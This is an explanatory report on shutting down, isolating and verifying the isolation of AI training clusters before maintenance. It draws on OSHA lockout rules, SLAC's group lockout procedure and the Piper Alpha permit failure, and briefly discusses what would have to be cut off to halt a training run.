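# Shutting down and isolating AI training clusters before maintenance, and verifying that it worked

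## What has to be stopped before work on an AI training cluster

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work together for weeks or months on one computation, called a training run, to produce an AI model. Before technicians replace failed processors, electricians service switchgear, or anyone opens a leaking coolant line, somebody has to stop the equipment, cut it off from whatever could power or restart it, and check that both steps worked. Occasionally people may want to stop the training run itself, because the software has behaved in a way its owners did not expect or an authority has ordered a halt, and this requires the same steps.

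Heavy industry has isolated equipment before maintenance for decades. US law requires lockout for much servicing work, which means that a worker sets a disconnect switch or valve to off, padlocks it in that position and keeps the key. The switch or valve is called an energy-isolating device because, unlike a stop button, it physically blocks the flow of energy. AI training clusters are harder to shut down and isolate because they can draw on several sources of energy, some of which come on automatically when another fails. Their software can also move to a different machine, so a job may continue elsewhere after the rack it was running on has been powered off.

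### The parts of a cluster

The arithmetic of training runs on accelerators, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Most of them are graphics processing units (GPUs). A server is a computer that contains several accelerators along with ordinary processors and memory, and runs an operating system. *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads* (2025) gives the example of a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs connected by fast links. Servers slide into tall cabinets called racks, which stand in rows in a data hall.

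In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account of a cluster that their employer, Meta, built with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The site has five buildings with four data halls each, and a power budget of 150 megawatts (MW). Each GPU rack holds 36 GPUs, so there must be about 2,300 GPU racks, each with two racks of cooling equipment beside it. Liquid cools the GPUs, which run too hot for air cooling. Meta budgets about 49 kilowatts (kW) per rack. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives about 140 kW for a newer site near Atlanta. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical rack at about 11 kW across the data centres surveyed.

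Two networks connect the machines. A fast back-end network lets the GPUs exchange results during training, and a slower front-end network provides general connectivity. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that storage is usually separate from the servers, which lets several training jobs share it at once. Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a run that staff can use to resume it. A checkpoint contains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, regardless of what has happened to the machines that produced it.

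Electricity reaches the racks through a chain of switchgear. At Meta's site, a main switchboard takes about 3 MW from the grid and passes it to smaller switchboards, which feed panels of up to 197.5 kW that each supply a handful of racks. The layout that Ardestani and colleagues describe implies 60 main switchboards. Most data centres also have backup power. If the mains fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) runs the equipment on batteries until engine generators start. Batteries, capacitors and pressurised coolant still hold energy after an electrician has cut the supply.

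Two control systems are small but important in a shutdown. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to servers, may restart jobs automatically. The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer inside a server, can switch the server on or off over the network. Meta's power budget for a rack lists the BMC under "Misc" with the boot drive and other small parts, and allows 50 watts per server for the whole category.

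### Off, isolated and verified

This report distinguishes between shutdown, isolation and verification because using the terms interchangeably leads to accidents. Shutdown means stopping equipment or software through its normal controls. Isolation means separating it, physically or logically, from anything that could power, restart or reach it. Verification means testing, separately from the command to shut down or isolate it, that it is off and isolated.

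These can differ widely even on a single server. Suppose a technician wants to replace a memory module in one server of a cluster that runs Slurm, a common scheduler, with Slurm's power-saving feature switched on. She asks Slurm to power the server down. The operating system halts, the fans stop and the console goes blank, so the shutdown looks complete.

A server's management controller keeps running after the server is shut down. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes these controllers as working separately from the operating system and allowing remote control "even when the system is shut down". SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers* adds that this requires only a connection to a power outlet. The server a technician is about to open therefore still has live electricity inside, and anyone with the controller's password can turn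 the rest of it on from another building.

A server can also power up without anyone's involvement. According to SchedMD's *Slurm Power Saving Guide*, Slurm automatically powers up a sleeping server after allocating work to it. Slurm runs a resume program supplied by the site, which could easily write one that sends a power-on command to the management controller. If the server fails to come up within a time limit, Slurm marks it as down and puts its job back in the queue. An older edition of the guide lists the cycle as numbered steps and says to repeat them indefinitely.

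The technician has ordered the server to stop but has not yet isolated it or verified the isolation. To isolate it, she would have to disconnect every power cord or lock the breaker open. She would also have to drain the server in the scheduler, which means moving or finishing its work and barring new work. To verify this, she would test for voltage and try to start the machine. If she pulls the cords but forgets to drain the server, it is safe to touch, but its job goes back in the queue and can start again on other machines.

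Verification is the step people are most tempted to skip, because the evidence that equipment is off usually looks good, though much of it is weak. A server that does not answer may be off, busy or unreachable. Weinschenk (2025), in *AI-generated operating procedures carry a safety risk*, recounts how staff at the software company GitLab used a tool in 2017 that could appear unresponsive while it was working normally. They concluded that it had failed, began troubleshooting by hand and accidentally deleted the main database.

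Power readings are better evidence than silence, but they can also mislead. Ardestani and colleagues checked the readings from their racks' power supplies against an oscilloscope and found that the power supplies consistently overstated consumption. Sensors on the panels upstream were more accurate, but each one covers several racks, so a low total doesn't show which rack is off. Meta has also tested filler software that smooths the cluster's demand on the grid by giving GPUs meaningless calculations whenever training pauses. The filler can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU, where the normal limit is about 1,000, so a high reading does not establish that training is under way. A reading near zero is much more informative, but only about the equipment behind that meter.

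The following cases, from an oil platform disaster to proposals for showing a foreign government that a cluster is off, test the same three states.

### Two reasons to shut down

The technician in the example wants to protect her hands and the server. Someone who wants to halt a training run, or take control of a misbehaving model, has to cut off a different set of things, though the two tasks overlap enough that people treat them as one.

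| What could undo the shutdown | To make hardware safe to work on | To stop a workload |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | Open and lock every feed to the equipment | Optional: a blunt way to stop local machines |
| UPS, generators, on-site batteries | Disconnect them, since they restore power automatically | Matters only where staff rely on a power cut |
| Stored energy in capacitors and coolant | Discharge or release it | No bearing |
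| Management controllers | Remove their power or block their commands on the affected machines | Block their commands on every machine that could run the job |
| Scheduler | Bar new work from the affected machines | Cancel the job and stop it from returning to the queue |
| Networks | Little bearing, apart from remote power-on | Close the routes to other clusters and to the outside |
| Checkpoints and weights | Leave them alone | Find and control every copy |

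Only the rack or switchboard that people are about to work on has to be made safe, and only until they finish. An electrician working on one panel doesn't need the training run in the next hall to stop, and her employer would much prefer that it continue.

Stopping a workload has no such boundary, and the run may not even fit inside one site. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company's Alistair Speirs contrasts a traditional data centre, which runs millions of separate applications, with Microsoft's new network of sites, which can all support a single training job. Lawrence (2026), in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*, calls spreading AI training over several sites for resilience a "non-starter" with current model designs, because the processors need to exchange data with so little delay. A job can therefore span several sites for capacity and still stall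 when one of them goes offline.

However, staff or an automatic scheduler can restart a stalled training job without the missing site if enough servers remain elsewhere and can access a checkpoint. Each job needs a minimum number of servers to run, and *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster failures, gives 4,096 as an example. Locks and open breakers can confirm that the machines behind them are safe to touch and aren't running the model, but not that the model has stopped running elsewhere.

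The two purposes can conflict. An investigator who has just halted a run may want the storage and logging systems to stay powered so that she can find out what the software did. Cutting power to the whole building would give an electrician the most thorough isolation, but it would hinder the investigation.

### Redundancy, and why maintenance may require an outage

Ordinary data centres do much of their maintenance without users noticing, because they have spare equipment. N is the amount of equipment a site needs to carry its load, so an N+1 site has one spare unit and a 2N site has twice what it needs. In a 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 44% of operators named 2N as their most common level of power redundancy and another 40% named N+1.

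Spare equipment helps with maintenance only if staff can route power and cooling around the part they are working on. The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres, ranks sites in four Tiers partly on this basis. Sites at Tiers I and II must shut down completely for maintenance, according to Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification*. A Tier III site is "concurrently maintainable": staff can take any single component or distribution path out of service for planned work while the computers keep running. Lawrence describes this as "zero scheduled downtime". Equipment failures or operator errors can still bring a Tier III site down. A Tier IV site also keeps running when an individual piece of equipment fails.

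Concurrent maintainability depends largely on cabling. In a version of the Tier table that Siemens reproduces, Tiers I and II have one path for critical power, while Tiers III and IV have two that are active at the same time. For this to work, each computer needs two power cords, one on each path, according to a presentation by Uptime Institute (2020). If an electrician trying to isolate a machine opens only one of the two feeds to its rack, the machine stays powered because the other feed takes over at once, as designed.

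AI training sites may have less of this slack. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) reports the conclusions of senior operations managers from ten organisations, whom the Uptime Institute gathered in January 2025. They expected the cost and performance demands of GPU systems to rule out redundancy for individual machines, so a failed server would have no spare to replace it. They also thought that a site below Tier III could face weeks of downtime or reduced capacity when maintenance required a shutdown. If a whole site failed, the model could be lost and training might have to start over, a risk that frequent checkpoints reduce. A planned stop should carry less of this risk, since staff can save the run first.

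The readout records expectations and contains no measurements. Its participants came from finance, manufacturing, healthcare and companies that rent out data centre space, and it does not list the companies that train the largest models. Still, at least one very large site fits the description. At its Atlanta site, Microsoft has done without on-site generators, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution for the GPUs, on the grounds that the local grid is reliable enough. The company does not give the site a Tier level, but claims 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of interruption a year. But a rack with only one supply path has to be switched off for work on that path.

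It is unclear how typical this is. When Uptime Institute (2025) asked operators about the resilience of their training infrastructure, only 69 answered, and their answers ranged from full fault tolerance to no redundancy. Lawrence, in an opinion piece, attributes the idea that training sites can skip concurrent maintainability, or even backup power, to the race between OpenAI, Google, Meta and others to train the best models. He doubts that most builders will do this. He argues that the computers cost so much more than the power equipment that leaving them idle to save on power equipment is a false economy, and that most sites will have to serve other customers who expect continuous service. He cites Applied Digital, which lost more than $60 million in production in early 2024 because of prolonged outages at data centres without redundant power. These seem like good reasons for a builder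 who expects a mix of customers, but they are weaker for a company that builds a site around one enormous training job.

How much computing capacity such a site loses to proper isolation depends on where the work is. If an electrician had to de-energise one of the 60 main switchboards in Meta's cluster, and there was no alternative path around it, about 1,400 GPUs would lose power on average. If the run could continue on the rest, the company would lose under 2% of its capacity during the work. If the run needed those GPUs and had no spares to replace them, the other 81,600 would sit idle too, and staff would have a strong reason to want the work finished early.

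Less redundancy leaves the electrician fewer sources of power to find and lock out, because each rack has a single cord with no UPS or generator behind it. Even without that backup power, the Atlanta site has batteries, which Microsoft installed to smooth the swings in demand that large training jobs cause.

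## The United States lockout rule, step by step

In the United States, an electrician who services a data centre works under two rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, covers machines that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy while someone is working on them. An electrical rule, 29 CFR 1910.333, covers shocks and burns from live parts. Both rules can apply when an electrician replaces a coolant pump, because the pump could start turning and its power cables could electrocute someone.

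The lockout rule exempts construction work and power installations that an electric utility controls exclusively. It therefore protects a crew servicing one data hall, while a crew building another on the same AI site comes under separate construction rules.

OSHA issued the lockout rule in 1989. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989) forecast that the rule would prevent about 122 deaths a year, along with 28,400 injuries serious enough to cause lost workdays and 31,900 lesser ones. A trade magazine article, ISHN's *OSHA The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout) 1910.147* (2017), gave a similar estimate of 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries. OSHA had published a review of the rule in 2000, but the article's figures were still estimates of the rule's effect rather than measurements. Measuring the effect would require comparing injury records from before and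 after 1989 and separating the rule's influence from changes in machinery and employment.

### Six steps in a fixed order

The rule in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, assigns most of the work to an "authorized employee", someone who locks out equipment in order to service it. Oregon OSHA, a state agency, reads the term to include anyone who isolates the equipment, releases stored energy or verifies the result. On that reading, a control room operator who opens a breaker as part of a lockout needs the same training as the technician who applies the padlock.

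Employers must write procedures that follow six steps in this order:

1. Preparation: before anyone turns the machine off, the authorised employee must know what kinds of energy it uses, how much, and how to control them.
2. Shutdown: someone turns the machine off by its normal procedure, in an orderly way that creates no new hazard.
3. Isolation: workers find and operate every energy-isolating device needed to cut the machine off from its sources.
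4. Locks: authorised employees fix a lock to each of those devices to hold it in the off position. Each lock must identify the person who applied it, and must be strong enough that removing it takes bolt cutters or something similar.
5. Stored energy: workers discharge, disconnect or restrain whatever energy remains. If it could build up again, they must keep checking until the job ends or the danger passes.
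6. Verification: before starting work, the authorised employee confirms that the machine is isolated and de-energised.

The order of the steps matters. The locks go on before anyone releases stored energy because a capacitor still connected to its supply would recharge. Verification comes last because it tests all the earlier steps, including whether the preparation found every energy source. If an electrician didn't know that a panel had a second feed from a UPS, she could carry out steps two to five correctly and the panel would still be live.

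An advisory appendix to the rule gives one way to verify isolation: workers make sure nobody is exposed, press the normal start button, and then return the control to "off" so that the machine doesn't start when power comes back. This works well for a machine with one start button, but a server can start from its front button, through its management controller, or because the scheduler has sent it work. Pressing the button tests only one of these routes, while disconnecting the power disables all three.

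To restart the equipment, the authorised employee first checks that it is intact, that nobody has left tools in it and that everyone is clear. Each worker then removes their own lock, and someone tells the affected staff before the machine starts. If a lock's owner has gone home, the employer can have the lock removed, but only after confirming that the owner is off site and making all reasonable efforts to contact them. Before the owner next starts work there, the employer must make sure they know the lock was removed.

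Sometimes a crew needs power partway through a job, for example to check that a new pump turns the right way. They have to clear away tools and people, remove the locks, run the test, and then repeat the whole isolation sequence before resuming work, even if the test was quick.

Employers can skip the written procedure for very simple equipment if they meet eight conditions, including that the equipment has one readily identified energy source and no dangerous stored energy. A rack with two power feeds doesn't qualify because it has two energy sources. Where employers need a procedure, they must have it inspected at least once a year by an authorised employee who doesn't use it.

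The rule also allows tagout, in which a worker hangs a warning tag on the isolating device instead of locking it. If the device can take a lock, the employer has to use one or show that tags protect people equally well. Tags don't physically stop anyone from operating the device, and employers must warn staff that tags "may evoke a false sense of security". Marking a server as drained in the scheduler works much like hanging a tag. It stops the scheduler and colleagues who respect the mark from using the server, but someone with the management controller's password can still turn it on.

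### Why an "off" command is not isolation

The rule defines an energy-isolating device as a mechanical device, such as a manually operated circuit breaker, disconnect switch or valve. The definition excludes "push buttons, selector switches and other control circuit type devices".

This is because a stop button usually sits in a low-power control circuit. Pressing it cuts the current to an electromagnet, which releases a larger switch, called a contactor, that interrupts the main supply. The main cables stay live as far as the contactor. A fault in the control wiring, or a second control panel elsewhere, can close the contactor again, and its contacts can also weld together and never open. The worker who pressed "stop" could not see any of this from the button.

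Padlocking the button doesn't help, because the lock holds only the button, not the contactor. *Power buttons not energy isolating devices*, an article from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, describes a 2003 letter in which an employer asked OSHA about fitting a bracket so that workers could lock a power switch off. OSHA replied that this "may be acceptable", but only if the switch was an energy-isolating device.

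A software "off" command, sent over the network to a server's management controller, is further from the main supply than a push button is. The definition doesn't mention software, but it would be strange to exclude a button wired directly to a contactor and accept a network message that passes through two computers. The command works well for step two, shutdown, but it can't substitute for step three, isolation.

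A circuit breaker that staff can open remotely is a harder case, because its contacts do physically separate. If the breaker can take a lock, a sensible reading is that staff open it remotely and a worker then walks to it, confirms that it is open and locks it. The lock must block the mechanism that closes the contacts. If it only disables the front handle, a later remote command could still close the breaker.

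### OSHA's letters on remote isolation

Manufacturers have tried for years to get remote isolation accepted. It lets a worker lock out a machine from a station beside it, which makes them less likely to skip the lockout than if they had to walk to a distant switch room. OSHA has answered in public letters, which explain how the rule applies but can't create new obligations.

In an early letter, OSHA (1998) accepted one "safety disconnect system" as performing the same function as an energy-isolating device. The system had a sealed box and certified equipment, and an independent laboratory had analysed its risks. Its indicator light was designed so that no component failure could turn it on while the machine was unsafe. According to ISHN's *Lockout or tagout?*, people widely took the letter to mean that any similar system would comply. OSHA has since archived the letter, with a warning that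 archived letters may no longer represent its policy.

OSHA (2007) gave a different answer about ElectroGuard, a system from the automation company Rockwell. A worker locks a remote station at the point of entry to the hazard, and control circuits cut off the electrical, hydraulic or pneumatic energy. Rockwell pointed out that the system met three recognised industry standards and asked whether it met the definition of an energy-isolating device. OSHA said it did not, because it worked through control circuits. Employers could use it only for minor servicing, such as small adjustments during normal production that are routine, repetitive and integral to using the equipment, and only after analysing the hazards case by case.

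In the letter, OSHA objected that ElectroGuard didn't fit the definition and that Rockwell hadn't shown it to be an adequate replacement. OSHA didn't claim that the system had failed or hurt anyone, or compare its failure rate with that of a manual disconnect, so the letter doesn't refute the view that a redundant, self-monitoring control system could be safer than a neglected manual switch. But it does put the burden of proof on the employer, which seems right when the person who would be hurt can't inspect the circuit.

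In January 2008, OSHA took the same position on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run much factory machinery. It would accept them only for minor servicing, and only after the employer had shown through a system hazard analysis that they gave effective protection. These controllers are probably the closest equivalent in the letters to a server's management controller, since both use software to control whether equipment runs.

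The minor servicing exception probably does not allow a data centre operator to replace failed servers without full isolation. The exception covers adjustments that are integral to production, and replacing a broken part looks more like ordinary repair, even though the work is routine and repetitive in a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs. An operator who relied on the exception would be taking a legal risk as well as a physical one.

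OSHA told Rockwell it could instead apply for a variance, which is permission to protect workers in a different but equally safe way. OSHA's *Letters of Interpretation*, an index of documents on the rule, lists permanent variances for only two companies, although the rule has applied across American industry for more than three decades. Nucor Steel Connecticut received one in 2016, which OSHA revoked in 2023, and Gestamp West Virginia received one in 2021.

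The rule has hardly changed. The index lists a 2016 proposal concerning the sentence that defines the rule's scope, and a 2019 notice concerning several paragraphs, including the definitions and the requirements for locks and verification. But as of July 2026, the latest amendment listed in the eCFR dates from July 2011, and the exclusion of control-circuit devices is still in force.

### Testing for voltage

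Section 1910.333, in the eCFR's *Subpart S—Electrical*, applies when work exposes people to electrical conductors. It requires employers to de-energise live parts before anyone works on or near them, unless doing so would add hazards or the equipment's design makes it infeasible. Parts below 50 volts are exempt if there is no increased risk of burns or arcing. Control devices such as push buttons may not be the only means of de-energising a circuit, so a software command alone is not enough here either.

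The electrical rule also requires everyone to treat a de-energised conductor as live if nobody has locked or tagged it out, because somebody could restore the voltage at any moment. People who run clusters could usefully adopt the same default.

To verify isolation, a qualified person must operate the controls or otherwise confirm that the equipment can't restart. A qualified person is someone trained to recognise live parts and work out their voltage. They must also use test equipment on the parts that workers will be exposed to. This test must include a check for backfeed, which is voltage that reaches a circuit from an unexpected direction. In a data centre, an electrician might open the breaker between a panel and the grid and find that a UPS is still energising the panel from the other side.

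A voltage tester with a flat battery or a damaged lead may show nothing on a live cable, so an electrician could mistake the cable for a dead one. To guard against this, the electrician tests a source known to be live, then the circuit, and then the live source again. The first check catches a tester that was already broken, and the last catches one that failed after that.

Federal law requires these meter checks only on circuits above 600 volts. NFPA 70E, a workplace electrical safety standard from the National Fire Protection Association, calls for them at lower voltages too, but it is not a federal regulation. The difference matters in data centres, where panels commonly run at 415 or 480 volts. An electrician who did only what 1910.333 requires could test such a panel with a broken meter, read zero and start work while the panel was still live.

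Indicator lights raise the same problem. If a lamp glows when a circuit is live, an unlit lamp could mean that the power is off or that the lamp has failed. The system that OSHA accepted in 1998 avoided this by using a lit lamp to mean "safe", so that a failed lamp would be dark and the worker would stay away. OSHA's *Standard Interpretations* lists a letter of December 2012 on whether an LED device can satisfy the verification requirements of the lockout and electrical rules. Such devices may be allowed on machinery, but 1910.333 requires a qualified person to test the parts that workers could touch, and a light on the cabinet door may be connected somewhere else.

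A power dashboard has the same weakness as the unlit lamp, because a reading of zero watts could mean that the server is off or that the sensor has stopped reporting. Checking the sensor against a machine known to be running, before and after the reading, would serve the same purpose as checking the tester on a live source.

### A server with two power cords

Under the lockout rule, workers don't need locks for equipment that plugs into a socket if unplugging it controls the hazard of an unexpected start and the person doing the work has exclusive control of the plug. This exception covers much ordinary server maintenance, and unplugging a server is far quicker than locking a breaker.

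A technician replacing a memory module in a server with two power cords qualifies for the exception only if she unplugs both and keeps control of both plugs. The sockets are usually at the back of the rack, so if she works at the front, a colleague tidying cables could plug one back in without her noticing. Keeping both plugs beside her or putting a lockable cover over each would prevent this.

If she pulls one cord and turns off the other socket remotely, as many data centre power strips allow, anyone with access to the power strip's software can turn that socket back on while the plug is still in it. Even if only she had the password, that would not be the same as holding the plug. OSHA has refused a similar request. J. J. Keller's *Does activating an emergency stop button or turning off a machine allow* (2025) reports that an employer asked whether the exception could cover other machines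 if the worker had exclusive control of the power switch, and OSHA said it could not.

Pulling the cords doesn't discharge the capacitors inside the power supplies, which matters far more to someone opening a power supply than to someone replacing memory. Servers that draw power from a shared metal bar in the rack have no cord to pull, so they need a different method of isolation.

### Group lockout, with SLAC as an example

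Servicing a main switchboard in a large cluster might involve electricians, cooling technicians and outside contractors, with several breakers to lock and more than one shift. Under the lockout rule, group procedures must give each person the same protection as a personal lock. One authorised employee takes primary responsibility for a set number of workers and must be able to find out who is still exposed. If several crews are involved, someone must coordinate them. Every authorised employee still applies a personal lock.

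The usual solution is a lockbox. The person in charge locks every isolating device and puts the keys in a box, and each worker then puts a personal lock on the box. Nobody can get the keys until everyone has removed their lock. The box also reduces the number of locks needed. If a leader and ten workers each locked four breakers, they would need 44 locks, but with a box they need 15 (four on the breakers and 11 on the box).

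SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California publishes its own *Group Lockout Procedure* (2026), last updated in August 2026. It has 28 steps and covers any lockout that involves several energy sources, crews, employers or locations, or a change of shift. SLAC wrote it for a physics laboratory, but these conditions describe a large cluster quite well.

| Person | Main tasks | What they sign |
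|---|---|---|
| Work scope owner, such as a project engineer | Appoints the lead worker, and two people to prepare and review the isolation plan | No signature in the 28 steps |
| Plan preparer | Lists every energy source, isolating device, store of energy and test location; prepares the lockout permit | No signature in the 28 steps |
| Plan reviewer | Reviews the plan independently | No signature in the 28 steps |
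| Lead authorised worker | Locks each device, performs or witnesses the tests, and puts the master lock on the box | Each lock and test on the plan, then the permit, to declare the system safe to work on |
| Qualified electrical worker | Helps with switching and tests for zero voltage | The voltage tests, unless the lead signs them |
| Each authorised worker | Checks the paperwork and the master lock, then adds a personal lock to the box | The permit, on joining and again on leaving |

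The first step is to write a plan. The preparer studies drawings and labels, consults people who know the equipment, and records where to do each test. A second knowledgeable person reviews the plan before anyone operates a switch. This planning is the best way to avoid missing a second feed, because an electrician can't lock or test a source that nobody has identified.

The lead worker then obtains permission to take the equipment out of service, warns the people affected and clears the area. At each isolating device, the lead puts on a red lock and tag, signs that line of the plan and puts the key in the box. If a switch has a viewing window, SLAC requires the lead to see that all the blades are fully apart. It also requires workers to open large switchgear breakers and withdraw them to the fully disconnected position, which leaves a physical gap between the breaker and the supply.

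Once every test is complete and signed, the lead puts a master lock on the box and signs the permit. Maintenance may begin only then. Each worker has to tell the lead that they are joining, read the plan, and check that every step is signed and the master lock is in place. They then sign the permit and add their own lock, since SLAC tells them to "never rely on another worker's lock."

However, they rely on another worker's tests. Workers can choose whether to walk round the isolation points and check them in person, and those who don't are trusting the lead's signature. The title of one OSHA letter in the index states that authorised employees "must have the opportunity to verify energy isolation" in a group lockout, and SLAC's optional walk provides that opportunity. Requiring everyone to do the walk would take longer, and on a job with dozens of workers and isolation points, some might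 do it without really checking. Still, the most exposed workers have good reason to do it, since they might find a mistake that was copied from one form to the next.

At the end of the job, each worker signs off the permit and removes their personal lock. The lead checks that all locks and signatures are accounted for, the guards are back on, the controls are off and people are clear. The master lock comes off after all the personal locks. The lead then removes the locks from the isolating devices in reverse order, unless someone familiar with the equipment has prepared a different restoration plan, and tells the equipment's owner or the affected workers that normal operation may resume. The supervisor should keep the paperwork for at least 12 months.

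If the work runs into another shift, the lockout must stay in place when the workers change. The federal rule requires an orderly transfer of protection between the workers leaving and those arriving, but lets the employer choose the method. At SLAC, each shift has a named lead, and everyone on the shift must know who it is. The incoming lead applies a new lock to the box or the isolating devices and must keep it there until the shift's work stops or another lead takes over. Workers check their own locks again at the start of every shift.

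The locks keep the equipment isolated through the shift change, but they don't show the incoming lead that a valve is missing or a repair is half finished. SLAC requires the outgoing and incoming leads to talk to coordinate the work, but its procedure doesn't specify what they must tell each other. The handover between shifts was one of the failures on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

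## Piper Alpha: how a sign-off system failed

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 110 miles from Aberdeen. On 6 July 1988, an explosion started fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 people, including two rescuers. The most likely cause is that the night shift restarted a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed one of its safety valves. The operator, Occidental Petroleum, had a paperwork system meant to prevent this mistake, and two supervisors signed the pump's paperwork shortly before the explosion.

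### How a permit to work should operate

The paperwork was a permit to work, a signed document stating what a crew may work on, how it is isolated and who must release it. SLAC's group lockout pairs a permit with personal locks. A site can also issue permits without locks, and the workers' safety then depends mostly on the signatures.

Job titles vary between companies, but the same roles are usually involved in a permit. The crew's supervisor requests it and describes the job. A representative of the plant's operators decides whether the job can go ahead and what to isolate. Whoever closes the valves and opens the breakers signs to confirm the isolation, and the plant's representative then issues the permit. The crew's leader signs to accept the permit and its limits. After the work, the leader hands the permit back, and the plant's representative inspects the job, cancels the permit and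 allows the equipment back into use. If the crew has to stop before finishing, the representative suspends the permit and the equipment stays out of use.

When two jobs involve linked equipment, each permit should carry the other's number, so that whoever cancels one knows to check the other first. Suppose one crew is repairing a pump while another has opened a pipe connected to it, and both rely on the same closed valves. If the pump crew finishes first and hands back its permit, the pump looks ready to run, but opening the valves would send fluid into the open pipe.

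### The evening of 6 July 1988

Piper Alpha had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid that is mostly propane. One pump could run while the other was on standby. According to the witness evidence to the public inquiry that Sylvester-Evans (1990) summarised in *Background*, staff took out a permit on the morning of 6 July to maintain pump A, which was due for a two-yearly overhaul and had a coupling that vibrated badly.

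Because the pump was already out of service, Occidental also had the pump's relief valve recertified. A relief valve opens to release fluid if the pressure gets too high. This one, PSV-504, was the last on the platform still waiting for recertification, and the job had its own permit. Contractors removed the valve in the early afternoon and covered the open pipe ends with blind flanges, which are solid metal discs. They recertified the valve but could not refit it that day because no lifting equipment was available, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*. Rather than work overtime, the crew suspended the permit until the next day.

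| | Pump permit | Relief valve permit |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Maintenance on pump A | Remove, recertify and refit PSV-504 |
| Location | 68-foot level | Module C, on the deck above |
| Usual place for the permit | Control room, in the pigeonhole for the 68-foot level | Control room, in the pigeonhole for Module C; in the Safety Office once suspended |
| State of the job that evening | Overhaul not yet started | Valve still off, blind flanges in its place |
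| Did the shift handover mention it? | Yes | No |

The crew returned the valve permit at about the time the shifts changed. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which condenses the inquiry's report, reports that the supervisor who suspended the permit returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff that the job was unfinished. The departing shift discussed the pump with the arriving one but did not mention the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log recorded it. The two permits did not refer to each other.

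At about 21:45 pump B stopped, and the operators could not restart it. Condensate was still collecting in the vessel that fed the pumps, and without a working pump they would have had to halt production. Pump A was the obvious alternative. *Gas Condensate Reinjection Pump Leak* (Marsh, 2023) reports that the night shift knew the day shift had taken pump A out of service but believed that work on it had not begun. They were right about the overhaul. A production supervisor collected the pump permit and signed it off so that the pump could return to service, and a maintenance supervisor signed it a little later. The explosion occurred at about 22:00.

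The first explosion may have involved very little fuel, but pipelines from other platforms fed the fires that followed. Managers on those platforms knew that Piper Alpha was in trouble and expected someone to tell them if they needed to shut down. The explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications, so no instruction came, and the managers took 30 to 60 minutes to shut down on their own.

### What the inquiry established and what it inferred

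The government appointed a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to lead the inquiry, which sat for 180 days and heard about 260 witnesses. The evidence about the paperwork is fairly good, because searchers found a copy of the valve permit in the wreck of the accommodation block, and survivors could describe the failure of pump B and the signing of the pump permit.

There is much less evidence about the leak. Nobody who saw the gas cloud or the explosion in Module C survived, and neither did any senior member of the platform's management. Investigators judged it impractical to recover the equipment from the seabed. Cullen concluded that the most likely cause was a release of as little as 30 kg of condensate, over about 30 seconds, through an unsecured blind flange where the relief valve had been. He had to infer that someone put pump A back under pressure, that the flange leaked, and that it leaked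 because it was loose.

The signatures on the pump permit and reports of activity around the condensate equipment just before the explosion support the inference about the restart. It is harder to establish that the flange was loose. The Herald reported at the time that Occidental's lawyer told the inquiry that Terence Sutton, a contractor who died in the disaster, had fitted it badly, but conceded that there was no direct evidence of how Sutton had done the job. Lawyers presenting evidence for the state thought that condensate vapour igniting inside the relief line could in theory have dislodged a properly fitted flange.

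The inquiry also considered explanations that did not involve pump A. In one, liquid entered a gas compressor and broke it. In another, hydrates, which are ice-like solids that form in wet gas, blocked the pipework behind pump B's own relief valve, and the valve failed while operators were trying to restart that pump. The Crown accepted that the hydrate explanation was technically feasible, but argued that it required a complicated chain of events and that survivors' evidence weighed against it.

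Lord Caplan, another Scottish judge, gave a similar account more than nine years after the explosions, in a civil case over who should bear the cost of compensation. He had not seen Cullen's report and had heard some witnesses who did not appear at the inquiry, so his judgment gives Cullen's account some independent support, though he faced the same gaps in the physical evidence. The Herald's *Hero and colleague take the rap for explosions which left 167 dead* reports that he blamed two of the dead by name, Sutton for the flange and Robert Vernon, the lead production operator, for repressurising the pump. Cullen had blamed neither by name and had severely criticised Occidental. Cullen's emphasis seems more useful for designing a permit system, since Vernon could hardly have acted on a permit nobody had told him about.

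### Which check would have stopped the restart

Assuming Cullen was right about pump A, a lock could have stopped the restart, but only if it had been fitted for the valve job. Staff on Piper Alpha did not lock isolation valves, according to a post on the blog moonmetrix that appears to be a repost of IChemE's account. To restart pump A, they had to restore its electricity and reconnect the air supplies to its suction and discharge valves, which they could then open from a panel beside the pump. If the only lock had been for the pump maintenance, someone would probably have removed it once the two supervisors had signed off the pump permit.

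The valve crew could have put its own lock on the same suction and discharge valves and left it there overnight. The night shift would then have had to find whoever held the key. Both of the contractor's technicians were on the platform, and either could have quickly explained the problem.

A spade, a solid plate bolted into a pipe to block it, would also have been a physical barrier. The Crown concluded that pump A was probably isolated electrically and mechanically but not spaded. Removing spades would have taken time, and the operators had only about 15 minutes between the failure of pump B and the explosion.

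A cross-reference between the permits would probably have worked too, with almost no extra effort. Even in a hurry, the production supervisor fetched the pump permit and signed it, and the maintenance supervisor then handled it. A note on it that PSV-504 was off would have been in front of both of them. Filing the permits together might have had the same effect, but Occidental sorted them by location, and the pump and its relief valve were on different decks.

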